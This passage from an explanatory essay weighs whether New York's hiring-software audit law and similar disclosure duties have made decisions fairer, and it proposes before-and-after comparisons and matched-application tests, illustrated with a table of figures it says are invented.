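The second part of Selbst's argument has held up better than New York's compliance figures might suggest. Gerchick and colleagues used the flawed audits to identify missing data, random test scores and duplicate results, and to make ten recommendations for future laws, including a public repository, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports. DCWP, and later the Comptroller, then had lists of published audits to check. Reports without dates, version numbers or applicants' backgrounds reveal a great deal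 about audits, but they are not good enough to show much about whether hiring software has become fairer.

There is less evidence that employers changed their habits. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. One employer told them that it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Only about half of the 2023 reports had a successor that could be found, which does not suggest that yearly audits had become routine.

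### The comparison that nobody has made

The best evidence of benefit in these cases is that outsiders gained information. Canadian lawyers learned from a published analysis how a work permit tool sorted their clients, and New York's audits gave researchers figures that employers had kept private. Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat showed that better audits can reduce pollution, but no study of the New York or Canadian duties has measured whether fewer people suffered a wrong or discriminatory decision.

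Hiring could become less equal even if employers stopped using biased software. Suppose the retailer abandons its software, which has an impact ratio of 0.73 for women, and its recruiters go back to reading every CV. If the recruiters' ratio is 0.65, the law has made hiring less equal. New York does not require employers to publish the ratio for decisions made without software, so neither applicants nor researchers can tell which is worse. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring employers to publish it.

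To find out whether an audit law works, researchers would need to measure outcomes before and after it takes effect, and do the same somewhere without such a law. The figures here are invented.

| | Impact ratio before | Impact ratio after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with an audit law | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Similar city without one | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |

The ratio rose by 0.10 in the city with the law. It also rose by 0.06 in the other city, perhaps because vendors released better software. Assuming that the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way, the law's own effect would be about 0.04 rather than 0.10. The true effect would be larger if national employers fixed their software everywhere because of the law.

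Researchers could collect their own data by sending employers matched applications under different names, as social scientists do. Gaebler and colleagues adapted this method to language models by changing the names and pronouns in real applications. The models, from 2024 or earlier, rated women and ethnic minorities moderately higher than men and white applicants. Sending such applications to real employers would test the software and the recruiters together, which is what matters to an applicant. This test would miss bias that depends on something other than the name, such as a gap in employment.

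The measurements have to start before a law takes effect. It is too late to collect them for New York, and Colorado removed another opportunity when it repealed its assessment duty. Connecticut's notice law in October 2027 and the EU's high-risk rules that December are new opportunities, but a research group would need to send out its first applications by the summer of 2027 to use them.
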